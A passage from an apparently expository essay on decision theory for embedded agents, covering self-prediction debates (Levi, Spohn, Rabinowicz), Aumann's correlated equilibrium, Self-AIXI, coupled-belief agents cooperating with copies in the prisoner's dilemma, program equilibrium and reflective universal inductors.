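Spohn's version doesn't need the weak thesis. Suppose a is now the worse option by 4. A bet on a that costs 10 and pays 15 is attractive, because the gain of 5 exceeds the 4 lost by choosing a. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 is unattractive, because the gain is only 2. Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, so the agent has no single betting rate for a.

Rabinowicz objects to both arguments. Spohn's argument, as he reconstructs it, assumes that an agent who takes the bet is certain that it will then choose a, but the weak thesis rules out such certainty about one's own choice. Against Levi, he argues that an agent may be willing to take the bet and choose a without being willing to take the bet by itself. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow car may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but won't accelerate if they are not sure they will swerve. Levi answers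 that a deliberating agent can have no such doubt, because the whole combination is under its control. On his view, an agent who wonders whether it will choose a is, for the moment, predicting rather than deliberating.

Levi keeps the argument but narrows its conclusion. He grants that an agent may consistently have probabilities for its options, as long as it doesn't use them to calculate what the options are worth, but he calls such probabilities useless for deliberation. James Joyce accepts that these probabilities do not justify a choice but argues that an account of free agency needs them. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rebuts the main arguments for the thesis and suggests many theoretical roles for such probabilities. Liu and Price defend the thesis differently, by relating it to what philosophers call transparency, which here means roughly that when I ask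 myself what I am going to do, the question becomes what to do.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a weaker claim, that even full information about a free agent and its situation does not always make its choice predictable. For example, a mismatcher hears each prediction and does the opposite. The claim is compatible with many successful predictions, including an agent's predictions of its own choices.

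Levi allows an agent to predict its later choices, as it would predict anyone else's. A player who chooses a strategy for the whole game treats its moves in round 50 as something it can decide now. But on Levi's view, it cannot decide them until round 50, so until then they count among the states. The line between agent and environment then separates the player from its future self, which is also where Orseau and Ring's environment can intervene.

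### A player's own act as part of the state

Game theory's best-known departure from Savage's separation is Robert Aumann's 1987 model, in which a state of the world specifies what every player does. The players share a prior over the states, each knows its own action, and each action is a best response given what its player knows. Aumann proved that the players' actions then follow a correlated equilibrium. The model needs no umpire to recommend actions, because the state already specifies them.

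For the two drivers at the junction, the prior could be the umpire's distribution, which gives probability 1/3 to each combination except both going. If all four combinations had probability 1/4 instead, a driver who goes would expect 3.5 but could expect 4 by waiting, so the assumption that everyone chooses well rules out the uniform prior.

The first prior gives a probability of 2/3 that driver 1 waits, and driver 1 shares this prior. Rabinowicz and Levi agree that this conflicts with the strong thesis. The common assumption that everyone knows everyone to be rational conflicts with the weak one, because a player who knows that it will choose rationally can rule out its own bad options. Rabinowicz thinks this second conflict is easy to repair, because for most purposes each player only needs to believe that the *others* are rational, that each of them believes this of the players other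 than itself, and so on. He does not know how to repair the common prior.

Economists such as Marco Mariotti (1995) have also doubted that Aumann's model fits Savage's theory. In Savage's theory, every act has a consequence in every state, but in a state where driver 1 waits, we can ask what would happen if driver 1 went only by imagining a departure from that state. States are also supposed to be independent of acts, but driver 1 expects driver 2 to wait with probability 1/2 if driver 1 waits and with probability 1 if driver 1 goes.

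Aumann's defenders can treat the prior as the view of an outside observer, as Harsanyi did with his. Driver 1 then needs only the probabilities of driver 2's acts given each of driver 1's own. But Rabinowicz points out that these conditional probabilities can bring back the probabilities Levi forbids, those a driver assigns to its own acts. Suppose driver 1 also adopts driver 2's expectations, that driver 1 waits with probability 1/2 if driver 2 waits and with certainty if driver 2 goes. To be consistent, driver 1 must then assign probability 2/3 to its own waiting. A driver who wants to deliberate as Levi recommends must therefore not adopt the other driver's expectations.

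Correlated equilibrium is still justified even if Aumann's argument for it fails, because players who follow Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure approach the set of correlated equilibria without sharing a prior. The dispute casts doubt on the claim that rational players would be in such an equilibrium from the start.

### How good an approximation is dualism?

Dualism, which places the agent outside the world it models, is false of any physical agent, even when there are no other agents. People and computers are smaller than their world, are made of the same matter and can break. Whether dualism is a usable approximation depends on how large its errors are, and some of these objections matter much more than others here.

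The world can change an agent, but this often matters little. Suppose a player's payoffs lie between 0 and 3 per round, its discount factor is 0.9, and the chance that something overwrites its strategy is at most 0.001 per round, whatever it does. If the player ignores this danger, it misjudges the total value of any strategy by at most 0.27 out of a possible 30, so the strategy that looks best to it is within 0.54 of the best strategy. If some actions make damage likely, the player can model damage as another result of its actions, as a robot does when it avoids stairs.

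An agent's small size undermines realizability, but regret minimization and infra-Bayesian hypotheses don't require a full description of the world, and both keep the agent separate from its environment. Self-knowledge is a problem mainly for agents that treat their present choice as something to predict. For them, Levi's advice to leave the choice out of the prediction is a reason to keep something like dualism while deciding. Following it would prevent the division by zero, but an agent that reasons by proof would still need a way to work out what its other options would lead to.

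The approximation can break down when others model the agent. An opponent that sees only past moves causes no problem, however cleverly it learns, because the player's subjective environment already includes its reactions to every history. Problems can arise when the opponent runs a copy of the player's program. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a dualistic player defects whatever probability q it gives to the other player cooperating. But if both copies follow the same deterministic program from the same starting point, they must make the same choice, so one can't cooperate while the other defects. Philosophers disagree about whether the player should therefore cooperate. Better estimates of q won't settle this disagreement, because the dualistic calculation treats q as independent of the player's own choice.

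## What changes when an agent predicts its own actions as part of the world?

A dualistic player defects against an exact copy of itself because it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. An agent that also predicts its own actions can drop this assumption, because what it learns about itself may be evidence about the copy. This requires its beliefs about itself to be linked to its beliefs about the rest of the world, and the earliest agent of this kind did not link them.

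### A separate model of oneself

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning all of it. It combines AIXI's mixture of environments with a mixture of strategies that it might be following. In each round, it estimates the value of each action, assuming that it will then behave as the mixture of strategies predicts, and takes the action with the highest value.

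Suppose Self-AIXI knows it faces grim trigger, has a discount factor of 0.9, and expects to defect from the next round onward. Defecting now is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, and cooperating now is worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, so it cooperates. In the next round, the same calculation leads it to cooperate again. As it gradually learns to expect its own cooperation, the value of cooperating rises to 20. The agent looks only one step ahead, but its model of itself comes to include the improvements it keeps making, so it ends up behaving like a long-term planner.

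Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's, but their proof assumes, without establishing it, that the mixture of strategies gives positive weight to Self-AIXI's own strategy. This is the grain of truth problem again, with the agent itself in place of the opponent. Wyeth and colleagues solved it with a reflective oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues did so independently at about the same time.

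The proof also needs an assumption about actions that the agent rarely takes. Suppose a door opens only after two pushes, and each push carries a small penalty. An agent that looks one step ahead pushes only if it expects to push again. If its model of itself predicts that it would give up after one push, it never starts, so it never finds out that it would have carried on. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that such failures occur only with exotic hypothesis classes. Meulemans and colleagues proved that they can occur even with AIXI's universal prior, at least for some choices of the programming language that determines the prior's weights. An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead may then never learn to respond well, even though its prior includes the truth.

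One remedy is to look further ahead as time goes on. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead has Self-AIXI choose its action at random in a small share of rounds, which makes it nearly optimal in the long run without Catt and colleagues' unjustified assumptions. As with Thompson sampling, this exploration can permanently end cooperation with grim trigger.

Even with these repairs, Self-AIXI remains dualistic. Its actions change only its beliefs about itself, and its observations change only its beliefs about the environment. So if it notices that it tends to cooperate, it learns nothing about an opponent that runs the same program.

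### Hypotheses about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues merge the two mixtures into one, as joint AIXI does. Each hypothesis is a "universe" λ, which gives the probability of the agent's next action a after any history h, and the probability of what the agent observes next, e, after that action. The observation includes the agent's reward. The agent's own prediction, ρ, is the average over all the universes in its class, weighted by their current probabilities w. In each round the agent updates these weights twice, once for its own action and once for what it then observes:

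w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) ÷ ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a) ÷ ρ(e | h, a)

AIXI makes only the second kind of update.

Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and considers two universes equally likely. In the friendly universe, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the hostile universe, each cooperates with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, its probability for the friendly universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.18. The players act independently in both universes, so neither choice affects the other. The agent's action is evidence about the other player's action only because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in.

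When the agent chooses a strategy, it ignores its predictions about its own actions and uses only its predictions of what follows each action, ρ(e | h, a). An embedded best response is a strategy with the highest expected discounted payoff under these predictions. In the example, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 and defecting has one of 1 + 2 × 0.18 = 1.36, so the agent cooperates. A dualistic agent with the same beliefs about the other player would expect that player to cooperate with probability 0.5 whichever action it chose itself. It would defect, because defecting would then have an expected payoff of 2 and cooperating only 1.

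Meulemans and colleagues say such agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. The clearest case is when every universe in the class is deterministic. Taking an action then rules out all the universes in which the agent would have done something else, and the agent picks the action that leaves it with the best prospects.

### Coupled beliefs

We can split each universe into a strategy π for the agent and an environment ν, which includes any other players. The agent's beliefs are uncoupled if the weight of every combination is the product of the separate weights, w(π, ν) = w(π)w(ν). Otherwise they are coupled. For each universe, Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity between agent and environment by

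S = log [w(π, ν) ÷ (w(π)w(ν))].

The average of S over all universes is the mutual information between strategy and environment, which is how much learning one of them would tell the agent about the other. (Here every universe must give every history a positive probability, so that the split is unique.)

In the example, the agent's strategy and the environment are either both friendly or both hostile. The friendly universe has weight 1/2, while the product of the separate weights is 1/4, so S and the average are both one bit. If the agent also considered mismatched pairs, with weights of 0.45 for each matching pair and 0.05 for each mismatched one, the average would fall to about 0.53 bits. If all four pairs had weight 1/4, the average would be zero, and the agent would learn nothing about the other player from its own choice.

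Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent with uncoupled beliefs makes the same predictions about its environment as a dualistic agent and has the same best responses. Wyeth and Hutter's result about independent programs suggested the same conclusion. So including itself in its hypotheses changes what a fully planning agent does only when its beliefs are coupled.

It is reasonable to expect some coupling, because different agents may share an origin, as programs built on the same model or animals with the same genes do, or may have found similar solutions to similar problems. Coupling can speed up learning. If a universe has prior weight w, the agent's total prediction error in that universe, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most log(1/w). If the friendly universe is real, this limit is one bit with the coupled prior and two bits with the uncoupled one. Coupling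 raises the limit for universes it makes less likely. Averaged over all universes, the coupled prior does at least as well as the uncoupled one, but this average uses the coupled prior's own weights, so it doesn't show that the prior is good.

AIXI's preference for simple hypotheses also produces coupling. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe and its opponent runs the same program. Describing the two separately takes about 2,000 bits, but describing the universe that contains both takes little more than 1,000, so S is roughly 1,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior is always coupled, and that some pairs of agent and environment have arbitrarily high similarity, whatever programming language determines the weights. The theorem doesn't establish how similar an agent should expect a given opponent to be.

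### Playing against a twin

The simplest test is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. If the other player matches the agent's action with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 2p. Cooperating is better if p is above 3/4.

| Probability that the other matches | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 1.0 | 2.0 |
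| **0.75** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **0.9** | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| **1 (an exact copy)** | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Some similarity between the players is therefore not enough to make the agent cooperate. In the earlier example, if the players cooperated with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the two universes instead of 0.9 and 0.1, p would be 0.68 and the agent would defect.

These calculations treat the agent's action as evidence about what the other player does, as evidential decision theory recommends. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. A causal agent therefore doesn't update on its own action when comparing its options, and it assigns the same probability q to the other player cooperating whether it cooperates or defects itself. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting is worth 1 + 2q, so the agent defects however similar the other player is.

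The case for causal reasoning is that the agent cannot influence the twin's choice and earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the twin does. Critics of evidential reasoning add that it can confuse a symptom with a cause. People who go to the doctor are ill more often than people who don't, but staying at home does not make anyone healthier. An agent that treated its own visit as a sign of illness might stay away to avoid the bad news. A common reply is that the agent already knows how it feels, and given this knowledge, the visit is no further evidence about its health. This reply is less convincing for an agent that is still unsure what kind of agent it is, because this uncertainty is what couples its beliefs.

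In favour of evidential reasoning, two evidential copies get 2 each, while two causal copies get 1 each. A causal copy can answer that it would have got 0 by cooperating while the other defected, but deterministic copies always make the same choice, so this never happens. Defenders of evidential reasoning, such as Arif Ahmed, have also constructed cases in which causal reasoning leads an agent to choose inconsistently over time.

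Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using the evidential rule. It lets agents reach cooperation in ways that the causal rule does not, and it suits current prediction models, which estimate what tends to accompany an action more easily than what would happen if someone intervened to change it. These are good reasons to study such agents, but they don't show that the evidential rule is the right one. An agent following the rule also uses probabilities for its own actions to work out what its options are worth, which Levi thought a deliberating agent should not do.

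### Learning that the other player is a copy

An agent usually has no proof that it faces a copy, but it may be able to learn this. Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round. Each agent assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and probability 1 − α to the other's strategy being an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic strategies.

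Cooperating earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player is a copy of the agent, and 1 less than defecting if it is not. The agent therefore cooperates if it considers a copy more likely than not.

Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn strategy would have defected in every round so far. Two copies would defect together with probability m, and two independent strategies with probability m². After a series of mutual defections, the probability of a copy is therefore α ÷ (α + (1 − α)m). Suppose that m falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over the first three rounds and eventually levels off at 0.1:

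| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability of a copy if α = 0.2 | Probability of a copy if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| **1** | 0.5 | 33% | 10% |
| **2** | 0.3 | 45% | 15% |
| **3** | 0.2 | 56% | 21% |
| **Very many** | 0.1 | They already cooperate | 34% |

With α = 0.2, both agents defect three times and then cooperate forever. Each starts to cooperate without having seen the other do so, because three matching defections indicate that they are probably copies. With α = 0.05, they are still copies, but they defect forever. The threshold is α = 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.09.

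The evidence can mislead. An agent with α = 0.2 also cooperates in round 4 against a simple program that always defects, and gets 0 instead of 1. A copy would have cooperated, so the agent knows that it is not facing a copy and defects from then on.

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a preference for simplicity justifies a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This favours any one pair of copies over any one pair of different programs. But there are far more pairs of different programs, so the comparison doesn't determine how much total weight pairs of copies should have.

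### Equilibria for agents that may be alike

Mutual cooperation in a single round is not a Nash equilibrium, so Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibrium concepts for agents with coupled beliefs. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's strategy is an embedded best response to its own mixture of universes, and the mixture gives the right probabilities for the play that occurs. This resembles Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, except that a player may believe that if it acted differently, it would find others acting differently too. In the ε version, a player's probability for any event may be wrong by up to ε.

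An embedded equilibrium removes the disagreement about what else would happen if a player deviated. It includes a probability distribution, known to all the players, over the universes that are possible given how the players are related. Each player uses the true probabilities for play that occurs and the shared distribution for actions with probability zero. If the distribution implies that the others' play would not change when one player deviates, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. If it contains only universes where the two players act the same way, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium of the single-round prisoner's dilemma, because a player that considers defecting expects the other to defect as well.

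This differs from correlated equilibrium, in which an umpire's instructions link the players' actions. There, a driver who ignores an instruction to wait does not expect the other driver to do the same. The closest precedent is dependency equilibrium, which Wolfgang Spohn proposed in the 2000s. It also allows a player's beliefs about the others to vary with its own act. This was a change for Spohn, who had earlier argued that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to its own options.

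The convergence theorems for fully planning agents have two conditions. Each player's mixture must contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the player's own strategy, and it must give every possible history a positive probability. Play then approaches the following:

| Setting | Further condition | Where play ends up |
|---|---|---|
| **Known repeated game in which everyone sees every action** | None | An ε-subjective embedded equilibrium |
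| **The same** | All players have the same mixture | Close to the play of an ε-embedded equilibrium |
| **Unknown game or private observations** | None | An ε-subjective embedded equilibrium in which private but related histories can correlate the players' actions |

For any ε above zero, the first two results hold from some round onward with probability above 1 − ε.

In repeated games, dualistic players in a subjective equilibrium always play as they would in some Nash equilibrium. Embedded players have no such guarantee, because some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces. To rule these out, the players must share the same mixture, a requirement much like Harsanyi's common distribution. The result is even weaker in unknown games, where Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under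 some beliefs. For example, each player may believe that any change in its behaviour would lead to a reward of 0 forever. So even if we know that play approaches such an equilibrium, we can predict very little about what the players will do unless we also know their priors.

In unknown games, the difference between embedded and dualistic players narrows. A dualistic player can include among its hypotheses that the environment instantly copies its action. If this hypothesis has enough weight, two such players learn to cooperate, just as embedded players do. But each dualistic player cooperates because it falsely believes that its choice causes the other's, whereas the embedded player's belief that the two choices have a common source can be true.

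### A predictor that predicts its own users

All of this assumes a grain of truth, which is harder to define for an embedded agent. Changing a dualistic agent's prior leaves its environment the same, but an embedded agent's true universe includes its own strategy, which depends on its prior. Changing that prior therefore also changes the universe that the prior has to include. As with AIXI, a class that contains only ordinary programs is too small to include the true universe.

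Meulemans and colleagues offer two solutions. One extends the reflective oracle from environments to universes. The other is a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which is a mixture over programs that can query the mixture's own predictions. For example, a program might query whether the mixture gives more than a 70% chance to the next symbol being 1. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only if the probability equals the threshold. Meulemans and colleagues prove that predictions consistent with all these answers exist, but do not know whether each prior has only one such set of predictions.

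| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| **What a program can ask about** | The output of any program that uses the oracle | The predictions of one particular mixture |
| **Programs that never produce an output** | The oracle divides their probability among the possible outputs | Their probability stays unassigned |
| **Priors** | Players can have different ones | All players share one |
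| **Queries** | No limit | A limit for each symbol, which the program must set before its first query |
| **Planning** | Over the whole future | A finite number of steps ahead, with small errors |

In the earlier matching pennies example, the reflective oracle had to divide the 0.08 probability of programs that never stop, and nothing about those programs determined how. The inductor leaves such probability out, and the agent can treat it as the probability that the universe, including the agent, ends.

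The limit on queries prevents an agent that uses the inductor from finding an exact best response. But if the agent plans further ahead over time and its errors shrink to zero, it satisfies the grain of truth condition. A group of such agents approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium in which each strategy is nearly a best response.

### Reading the other player's program

Agents can also cooperate in a single round if they can read each other's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium for games in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the text of the others before it chooses an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit this program:

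> If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Two such programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. The programs compare texts without running each other, so they avoid the regress that arises when programs simulate each other.

Causal reasoning is enough in program equilibrium, which is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players choose programs instead of actions. If a player submits a different program, the opponent's program reads it and responds, so the change causes the opponent's defection. An embedded agent, by contrast, cooperates with a copy that cannot observe it.

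Comparing texts is also fragile, because a single extra space would end cooperation between two programs that do the same thing. Mihály Bárász and colleagues addressed this in 2014 with programs that each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Two such programs find the proofs and cooperate even if their texts differ, because of Löb's theorem, which also led the agent in the previous section to take $5 instead of $10. Embedded agents can infer that they are similar from behaviour, without proofs or each other's code, but they may be wrong, and whether they cooperate depends on their priors.

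### From ideal agents to trained models

No computer can run the agents in these theorems, because a mixture over all programs is uncomputable even without an oracle. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in large models that predict text and other sequences. Such a model can predict both what an AI system will observe and what it will do, and it always returns a prediction, so it never gets stuck simulating others that simulate it. Many systems also run on the same underlying model, and this kind of shared origin makes coupled beliefs reasonable.

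However, the guarantees do not carry over to a trained model, because it is not a Bayesian mixture over all programs and its predictions about systems like itself depend on its training data. Developers also usually start with the predictive model and adjust its behaviour according to past rewards, while the agents in the theory use their predictions to plan. If two such systems learned to cooperate in a repeated game, this would not show that either treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, since the prospect of later punishment could produce the same behaviour. A single round in which the systems cannot see each other's choices would be a better test, especially if the experimenters varied how similar the two systems were.

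### What would accompany an action never taken?

Giving every history a positive probability keeps an embedded agent from dividing by zero when it considers an action it is sure it won't take. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition, but the hypotheses that meet it can then determine what the agent does.

Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it and the other player will both cooperate in the next round, so cooperating is worth about 2. It has to estimate the value of defecting from the remaining 0.1%, the universes in which it defects. If the other player also defects in nine tenths of these, measured by weight, defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and the agent cooperates. If the other player instead cooperates in nine tenths of them, perhaps because the agent's defection would be an accident that affects only itself, defecting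 is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and the agent defects.

The two agents make the same forecast for the next round, but one cooperates and the other defects. The defector will see what the other player does, while the cooperator gets no evidence about whether it was right to expect mutual defection. The cooperator can keep cooperating forever because of hypotheses to which it gives almost no weight.
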